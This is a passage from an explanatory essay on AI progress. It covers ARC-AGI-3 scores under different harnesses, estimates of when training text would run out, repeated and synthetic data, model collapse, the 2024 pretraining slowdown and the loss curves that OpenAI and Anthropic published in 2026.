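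OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it said the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol had puzzled its researchers, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of the game in which no leading model had got past the first.

The table lists the results, with the cost of a full run where ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it. A co-author of the July post estimated the figure for Sol with OpenAI's features in *GPT-6 Astra*, a discussion that kibae started on the forum Hacker News.

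| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | roughly 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result | 62.7%, $26,098 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different columns. The technology site TNW made this mistake and corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Within either column, Astra is far ahead of the model it replaced. The bottom row shows how much memory mattered. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

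Chollet had objected to elaborate harnesses when the test came out. He argued that the people who build them supply the intelligence, and that a true AGI would need no human in the loop. This is a good objection to a harness that engineers have tailored to the games, but it is weaker against OpenAI's. The co-author said that OpenAI's harness uses the default settings of ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool, and that nobody had tuned it to the test. People who play the games also remember their earlier turns without writing them down. The Standard figure remains better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface, but 99.9% is more relevant to whether a machine can now learn these games. ARC Prize has decided to publish both from now on.

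Astra also learned the games quickly. Using the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The baseline here was the median among players who completed the level. ARC Prize admitted that it had expected even an AI that solved the games to need much more exploration than a person, and had thought this difference would continue to separate the two.

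This result comes closest to what Chollet defined in 2019, since every action is a piece of experience with an unfamiliar task. But it leaves out everything Astra learned before the test, which his formula also counts. People have years of experience with games and objects but have learned from far less text than a language model, and nobody has a good way to measure both kinds of experience on one scale.

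### Whether new versions move the goalposts

The complaint applies most strongly to the first version. In 2024 ARC Prize said that a solution would, at a minimum, open up "a completely new programming paradigm". A few weeks after o3's result, Chollet wrote in a post that Willison preserved that people didn't appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was. He explained that failing it showed a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations, but a system could pass with only some fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned skills). The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader of ARC Prize's statement would have expected a solution to mean more than Chollet later said it did.

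Chollet gave his warnings about the later versions before the results came in. In *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet*, a talk shared in April 2025, he described ARC-AGI-3 and said he planned to release it in 2026. Reasoning models were then scoring in single digits on ARC-AGI-2, so he was not responding to models having beaten it. The summary of the talk also says that high scores would not show that a system is an AGI. ARC Prize repeated this when it launched the third version, and again in September, when it called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

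The project's stated aim also requires new versions. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it uses each test to measure how far current AI falls short of that. When models master one test, the designers look for another that people find easy and models find hard. The series would end when they can't find one. Failing an ARC test therefore counts against a system being AGI, but passing one does little to prove that it is.

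The time between the release of each ARC version and a high score on it has kept shrinking, which is evidence about the speed of progress. High scores can't refute Chollet's view that AGI needs new ideas, though, because passing ARC doesn't show that a system has general intelligence.

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score | Time from release to later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% | 87.5%, December 2024 | About 5 years |
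| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% | 92.5%, July 2026 | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 | Under 6 months |

Some of the acceleration may be due to companies paying more attention to ARC. Few cared about it in 2020, but by the end of 2025 four leading developers were reporting ARC scores for their new models. Still, in March 2025 Kamradt presented ARC-AGI-2 as a way to expose gaps that would not close spontaneously through "scaling up". Those gaps closed within a year and a half, through some mixture of larger models, reinforcement learning and practice on similar puzzles. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

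### Chollet's revised forecast and a fourth version

Chollet made one forecast with a timeframe. When ARC Prize released the third version, somebody asked him when a leading model would saturate it, and he answered "in about a year", depending on how much developers targeted it. After Astra's launch, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected and that its speed would surprise many people. A commenter copied this post into the Hacker News discussion.

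The forecast named a task and an approximate date, and he admitted at once that it was wrong. But it was about the test and implies no particular date for AGI. He also did not give up the theory behind the tests. The September post he reviewed for ARC Prize says that Astra is meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

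ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger already refer to a fourth version, ARC-AGI-4, with innovation as its theme. It will be harder to score than the first three because somebody has to decide whether an invention is new and worth having, whereas a grid is either right or wrong and a game records when a player has won.

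## The forecast that training text would run out

Chollet believed that OpenAI had paid for large numbers of artificial puzzles to train on. The limited supply of human-written text gives developers a more general reason to manufacture training data. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that a larger model needs proportionally more text, so a developer who keeps scaling must eventually run out. In November 2022 a team at Epoch AI estimated when that would happen.

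### The first estimate

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text existed and how fast training sets were growing, then calculated when the largest training set would match the total amount of text.

They estimated that between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words of text might be available in total. Developers mostly wanted better writing, so the team separately estimated the stock of high-quality text, meaning text that had passed some filter such as peer review or readers' votes. They counted digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code, which came to between 1.5 and 7 trillion words. They assumed that these sources would make up 30 to 50% of a high-quality training set, as in existing ones, which gave a total of 9 trillion words, with a 90% range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. They expected this stock to grow by 4 to 5% a year,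 in line with the world economy.

Training sets were growing much faster, and the largest already held about 2 trillion words. The team projected their growth in two ways. The first extended the historical trend, in which size doubled every 15.8 months. The second used forecasts of computing power to calculate how much text the Chinchilla recipe would require, which rises with the square root of the computation. The central estimate for when training sets would use up the high-quality text was mid-2024 on the first projection and early 2024 on the second, and neither 90% range extended past 2025. For low-quality text, the central estimates were 2032 and 2040.

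The team did not predict that progress would stop on those dates. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a post about the results, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called it unrealistic to assume that the trends would continue without major gains in data efficiency. After polling some of their colleagues, they estimated a roughly 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

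### The revision

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) published a new estimate in June 2024. They put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the new paper, gives an 80% chance for that range of dates and a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock. It names two findings behind the change:

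- The 2022 estimate had assumed a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books. Later research showed that web text could train better models than curated text if developers filtered it carefully. There is far more web text, so this multiplied the stock by five.
- Models can train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

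Together, the two changes multiply the old estimate by 10 to 25. That estimate was 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, so the result is 110 to 280 trillion tokens, close to the new figure. The team recalibrated by changing how they estimated the stock of text, and they explained why, but they still compared that stock with the growth of training sets.

A stock almost thirty times larger moved the central date by only about four years, from 2024 to 2028. If the stock is S, the largest training set is D, and training sets grow g-fold each year, the two meet after

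$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln g}$$

years. The table applies this to both estimates, ignoring the slow growth of the stock. The 2024 rows start from Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 15 trillion tokens. They assume that training sets double each year, because Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth in pretraining computation at fourfold a year, and the Chinchilla recipe then calls for twice the text.

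| | Stock (S) | Largest training set (D) | Yearly growth (g) | Years until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 estimate | 9 trillion words | 2 trillion words | 1.69 | 2.9 |
| With twice the stock | 18 trillion words | 2 trillion words | 1.69 | 4.2 |
| 2024 estimate | 300 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 2 | 4.3 |
| With twice the stock | 600 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 2 | 5.3 |

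The first row gives a date in 2025, about a year later than the paper's central estimate, which came from a model using ranges instead of single numbers. Doubling the stock delays the point at which training sets reach its size by one doubling time of the training sets, 15.8 months in the 2022 rows and a year in the 2024 rows, so even large finds of new text add little time. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding private messages and closed social media could bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens but would postpone the bottleneck by only a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use much of this extra text, because of privacy law and because rival companies hold the data.

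How developers choose to train their models matters about as much. A smaller model trained on more text than the Chinchilla recipe advises is cheaper to run for millions of users. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they exceeded the recipe fivefold, and by 2025 if they exceeded it a hundredfold. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 exceeded it tenfold. A developer who had used all the text could still train a larger model on the same text. Epoch estimated that this would be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in ordinary scaling before the gains levelled off.

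### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. In one comparison, two models of 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. One saw 178 billion different tokens, and the other saw 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They fitted this equation to their runs:

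$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the equally useful amount of fresh text. The fitted constant R* is about 15. Four passes through a text are worth 3.7 times its length in fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and further passes can never raise this above 16 times. Mixing Python programs into the training set could also double the effective amount of text, even when the tests were in ordinary language.

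A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. The equation cannot represent this rise, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which it happened. Kim and colleagues studied the problem on a training set of 200 million tokens. They made weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values, up to 30 times stronger than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their result.

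If training sets double each year, a saving of that size would postpone the shortage by 2.4 years. But Llama 3's training set was 75,000 times larger than the one in this experiment, and the only evidence that the saving would persist at that scale is an extrapolation.

### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write new training text. The best-known objection is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse.

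In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues further trained a small language model on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. The next model trained on that collection and wrote another, and so on. When they kept none of the original articles, average perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the originals, the damage was minor.

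When each model is trained on text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a certain village, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village, and a model trained only on those sentences can't learn that it exists. Over many generations the text becomes less varied. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified case, the process ends with a model that produces only one output.

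The experiment was harsh, since developers have no reason to throw away their human text each time they train a model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. The researchers trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Loss rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones.

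Having more data doesn't fully explain this, because models also got worse, though more slowly, when the training set grew each round but contained only the latest model's stories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear model, replacing the old data adds the same amount of error in every round. If the data accumulates instead, round n adds only 1/n² as much error as the first round, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error.

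Their result has limits. With one kind of image model, error still rose slowly even when they kept the real photographs of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. The small models were protected by a lasting supply of text much better than their own, which didn't have to be human.

More recent methods keep generated text close to human writing. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite web pages that developers' filters would normally discard. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a generator that writes new passages from a limited collection of human text and is rewarded for those that help the model being trained. *RePro* also cautions that generated text is harder to use in pretraining than in later stages, partly because it lacks variety.

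### Problems with answers that software can check

Reinforcement learning avoids much of this difficulty when a program can check the answers, because the model then learns from attempts that are better than its usual output. In the collapse experiments, by contrast, nothing removed the models' mistakes before the next generation learned from them.

Among the substitutes for human-written text, synthetic data has the clearest record in leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers trained reasoning models on millions of chains of reasoning that the models had generated themselves, with verifiable steps. Genewein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks had started to play a major role in training language models. The gains of o3 and its successors on ARC, and much of the progress in mathematics, came after developers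 adopted such training, although larger models and more computation per answer also contributed.

Synthetic data works less well where answers are hard to check. The same safety report gives creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses as examples, and warns that errors in generated data could accumulate there. In 2024 Epoch AI wrote that synthetic data reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, and the most impressive results of 2026 were in those areas.

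### Shortage without a stop

Training sets reached the 2022 paper's estimate of the entire stock of high-quality text roughly when the paper predicted. Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, more than the paper's central estimate of 9 trillion. Training sets could keep growing because the estimate had left out most of the web text that later proved useful.

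It is hard to establish whether they are now near the larger limit. Elon Musk said in a livestream that AI training had already "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", but he gave no measurement (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and says that training sets are approaching this limit. Epoch abandoned a similar figure in 2024, and Llama 3's training set had already exceeded it. The disagreement is mostly about which web pages are good enough to count. By Epoch's broader count, the range of likely dates for running out only began in 2026.

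Companies now compete and pay for good text. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block the programs that collect text for AI companies, and that Reddit earns about $60 million a year from licensing its discussions. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 described AI companies ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time, in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk"). At 100,000 words each, a million books come to about 125 billion tokens, less than 1% of Llama 3's training set. Because the quantity is so small, the buyers are presumably after better text or text that isn't online.

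For some purposes, text has long been scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues noted in 2023 that most languages had several orders of magnitude less text than a large model needed. After filtering, one standard web collection had only about 100 million tokens each for languages such as Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also describes medical text, mathematical text and good code as scarce.

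The predicted shortage of training text has not stopped AI progress. Models kept improving through 2026 with better filtering, repeated data and reinforcement learning. Villalobos and colleagues had said that broadly similar remedies might invalidate their forecast dates. Kebande (2026), in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, still lists "peak data" among the limits on AI, but offers no new measurement of it.

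Scarce text may still have slowed pretraining or made it more expensive. It may also have pushed developers towards mathematics and code, where they can generate as many checked examples as their budgets allow. These effects are hard to confirm because there is no comparison case in which human text was unlimited, and because developers had good commercial reasons to work on code anyway.

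## The pretraining slowdown of 2024 and the loss curves published in 2026

In November 2024, while Epoch AI was estimating when text would run out, journalists reported that the newest and largest models were improving less than their developers had expected. Their sources were mostly unnamed employees, and outsiders couldn't check the claim because companies kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in 2026.

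### The reports of November 2024

On 9 November The Information published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*. It reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had matched GPT-4 after about a fifth of its training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees doubted that Orion was reliably better at coding.

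Two days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations* that Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to start his own company, said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On 13 November, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* that OpenAI's Orion had fallen short on coding questions outside its training, Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. It also reported that Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

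Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that week by posting "there is no wall" on X. This didn't strictly contradict Sutskever, who was talking about pretraining. Altman could have meant progress by any route, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, two months earlier. In December Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference, without giving a date, that pretraining as the field knew it would "unquestionably end", because computing power was growing but the supply of internet data was not.

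The idea spread quickly. In January 2025, Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall". He warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that more pretraining was the path to more advanced models.

Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024) that it was premature to declare the end of scaling. They noted that industry leaders had abruptly switched from promising that bigger models would keep improving to promoting inference scaling, and advised readers not to give insiders' forecasts much weight. They expected inference scaling to bring large gains in mathematics and programming, where answers are clearly right or wrong, and smaller gains in work such as writing. They also thought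 that products and adoption, more than ability, were limiting AI's effect on the economy.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not top the benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy estimated that it had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and found it slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to.

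OpenAI's launch figures show the same pattern. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, the company's standard model. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 87.3%. GPT-4.5 also cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o.

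Marcus called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger". That was harsh, since the model had quadrupled its predecessor's mathematics score without reasoning training, but few customers had a reason to pay 30 times as much for it. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API, and it did so in July.

### How reasoning models added a second source of gains

Reasoning models improved on mathematics so much faster because developers had found a way to build on a pretrained model without lowering its loss. In outline, it works like this:

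1. Developers start with a pretrained model that sometimes solves a problem if it writes out its working. OpenAI credits GPT-4 with being good enough at this to motivate the later reasoning models.
2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. These often include useful habits, such as checking a result or giving up on a bad approach.
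3. The model can now make good use of a longer chain of reasoning, so extra computation per question buys more accuracy.
4. The improved model sometimes solves problems that it never solved before, and developers can train it on those next.

Pretraining still matters in the second step. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, 64 independent tries give a 47% chance of at least one success to learn from. If its chance is 0.01%, 64 tries give less than a 1% chance, and the model usually learns nothing. A better pretrained model can therefore learn from more problems during reinforcement learning.

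The Chinese company DeepSeek isolated the effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). It applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks to a finished pretrained model, without first showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Since the base model was the same, better pretraining could not have caused the rise.

Broader measures also show the change. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score started rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch cautions that,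 within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, used more computation to produce answers, and had models write out their reasoning, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

Some of this speed may have been temporary. A forum comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* pointed out that developers had started with small reinforcement-learning runs and could enlarge them quickly until they used about as much computation as pretraining. After that, both would have to grow together, and progress might return to its earlier pace. On this view, reinforcement learning had brought later gains forward by less than a year.

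### The published losses

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models, meaning its models after pretraining. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they could monitor and understand their models better.

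Anthropic followed on 4 December, publishing its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper argued that loss alone was a poor basis for such limits. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

The precise losses in the next table come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curve and reveals three powerful internal models"). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's AI speed-limit proposal") gives the same values for the models from GPT-4o to o3. The capability scores use Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

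| OpenAI model | Released | Loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
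| Unreleased model | (November 2026) | 0.732 | 2.08 | |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, went through the other points on OpenAI's chart. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5's loss was close to GPT-4.5's.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because only a few of the models came out after February. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports METR's range as four to ten times.

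*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
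| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
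| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

### Did pretraining stand still?

Pretraining progress at OpenAI nearly stalled after GPT-4, judging only by the loss of released models. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so METR's figure of 0.022 a year gives a misleading impression of slow, steady decline. Over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by only about 0.008. GPT-5.2 was still at roughly the same level 33 months after GPT-4. The reporters of November 2024 had therefore identified a real slowdown.

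From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the capability score still rose by 22 points. On Epoch AI's own index, OpenAI's best score then rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the switch to reasoning models.

That conclusion understates what pretraining researchers achieved, because they can use a better method to cut costs instead of loss, and a chart of loss against time doesn't show those savings. GPT-4o launched at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4. Prices are only a rough guide to a company's costs, but a gap that large suggests that OpenAI had learned to reach GPT-4's loss with a much cheaper model.

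Some models on the plateau also probably reused an existing base model, so not every point is a failed attempt to do better. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, as one would expect if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model. The three Claude Sonnets have identical losses too. Reinforcement learning was producing large gains on existing base models, so companies had less reason to pay for new ones.

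GPT-4.5 is the best evidence of what happened when OpenAI paid for a larger pretraining run. The loss fell to 0.876, so pretraining had not stopped working. But OpenAI went back to base models with higher losses for its next products, and o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite its weaker base. This looks like a temporary price wall, in which a larger model was available but cost too much for what it offered. A data shortage seems less likely, since OpenAI had enough data to train GPT-4.5.

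The evidence for a slowdown at Anthropic is weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a clearly lower loss than Claude 3 Opus, which came out only a few months earlier. Anthropic's losses then stayed flat from June 2024 to at least February 2025. That flat stretch fits Bloomberg's report that the larger Claude 3.5 Opus was late, but the published losses don't show how that model turned out. Google has not published a curve, so Bloomberg's claim about Gemini remains unconfirmed.

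The plateau ended in 2026. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.115 lower. The loss of Anthropic's November model is also well below that of any model it had in early 2025. Sutskever had said that pretraining would end "as we know it", which leaves room for pretraining with new methods, but anyone who took him to mean that base models had stopped improving was shown to be wrong within about fifteen months. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor made the better forecast. They doubted that scaling was over and expected the gains from reasoning to be strongest in mathematics and programming.

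### Objections to the measurements

OpenAI's test set is small and contains only the company's own code. A model trained on more code, or on code in a similar style, would score better without being better at anything else. OpenAI partly acknowledges this, noting that code prediction is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. It chose the code anyway because its researchers rely most on that score. The small size matters less when comparing models, because an unusually easy or hard file affects every model's score.

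Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its own MAI-2 base model on the same set and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If OpenAI's losses had fallen only because its newer models trained on other parts of the company's code, Microsoft's model should not have done so well. The two companies have worked closely together, though, so the test is not fully independent.

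A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could distort the curve more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually means the same file is cut into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole file as well as GPT-4 would have a per-token loss of 0.958, which is GPT-4's 0.91 divided by 0.95. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a clear improvement, and the plateau would start a year later than it seems to. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change.

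The tokenizer correction also affects how disappointing GPT-4.5 was. Under the corrected Hoffmann equation, ten times the computation removes about a third of the distance between a model's loss and the floor. OpenAI has since reached a loss of 0.732, so the floor can't be higher than that, and GPT-4's uncorrected loss was at least 0.178 above it. Removing a third of this distance would have brought GPT-4.5 to 0.85 or lower, but its loss was 0.876. By this calculation it fell short of the scaling law, as the employees had complained. If GPT-4's comparable loss was 0.958, however, GPT-4.5 improved by 0.082, which is what the equation predicts for a floor of about 0.71. Neither result is firm, because both rely on Karpathy's rough estimate and on constants fitted to other text. But they show that a small uncorrected change in the tokenizer could make a normal result look like a failure.

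The fall in 2026 is much harder to explain this way. Willison describes an experiment in which seven models from the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families returned the same token count, which suggests that they share a tokenizer. Microsoft says that MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer. For comparisons across companies, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which would remove the problem.

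Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, given the small test set. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan's criticisms included a list of ways a developer could make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training or adding other objectives. He was worried that companies would use them to evade a limit, but the same choices could also shift a company's curve by accident. Anthropic's record low losses in the same year make it less likely that OpenAI's curve was purely an artefact, though they don't confirm that its bend was as sharp as it looks.

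The size of the 2026 improvement depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody knows, so the table compares GPT-4o with GPT-6.2 Astra for three possible floors. The last column uses the earlier result that halving a model's distance from the floor takes about 49 times the computation. That result comes from ordinary text, so the column is only an illustration.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4o's distance above it | GPT-6.2 Astra's distance above it | Share removed | Equivalent increase in computation |
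|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.604 | 0.461 | 24% | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 35% | 12 times |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 70% | 900 times |

If the floor is near 0.7, OpenAI has made an enormous advance and has little room left to reduce the loss, but if it is near 0.3, the advance was more ordinary and most of the possible reduction remains.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI systems automating the research. It says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

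The LessWrong user gw (2026) replied to METR in *gw's Shortform* with a simpler explanation for the bend in METR's chart. gw wrote that it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend, the company finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than it had used for earlier pretraining runs. It could fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then train several larger models in quick succession. The timing fits, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw did not claim to know this was true, but called it the default explanation and criticised METR for leaving it out.

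The two accounts overlap, but they imply different futures. Catching up happens once, so loss should fall more slowly after OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computers. Automation could sustain the faster pace or increase it, because each better model would help to design the next. The data can't yet distinguish between these possibilities. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, about twice METR's rate for the years before 2026 but only about a quarter of its later rate. A return to the average would therefore feel like a sharp slowdown.

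Anthropic's curve is of limited help because its recent speedup depends largely on an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. With released models only, the rate after Mythos Preview was between 0.02 and 0.03 a year, hardly different from before. Unreleased models make a company's recent progress look faster because they appear on the chart without the usual delay between training and release.

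Outsiders had already guessed that Anthropic had improved its pretraining. When Mythos Preview did much better than earlier Claude models, the company credited human research and kept the details secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested pretraining had become larger or better. Mythos Preview's lower loss, 0.250 compared with 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is consistent with this, but Anthropic released other models between the two, and some of the improvement may have first appeared in those.

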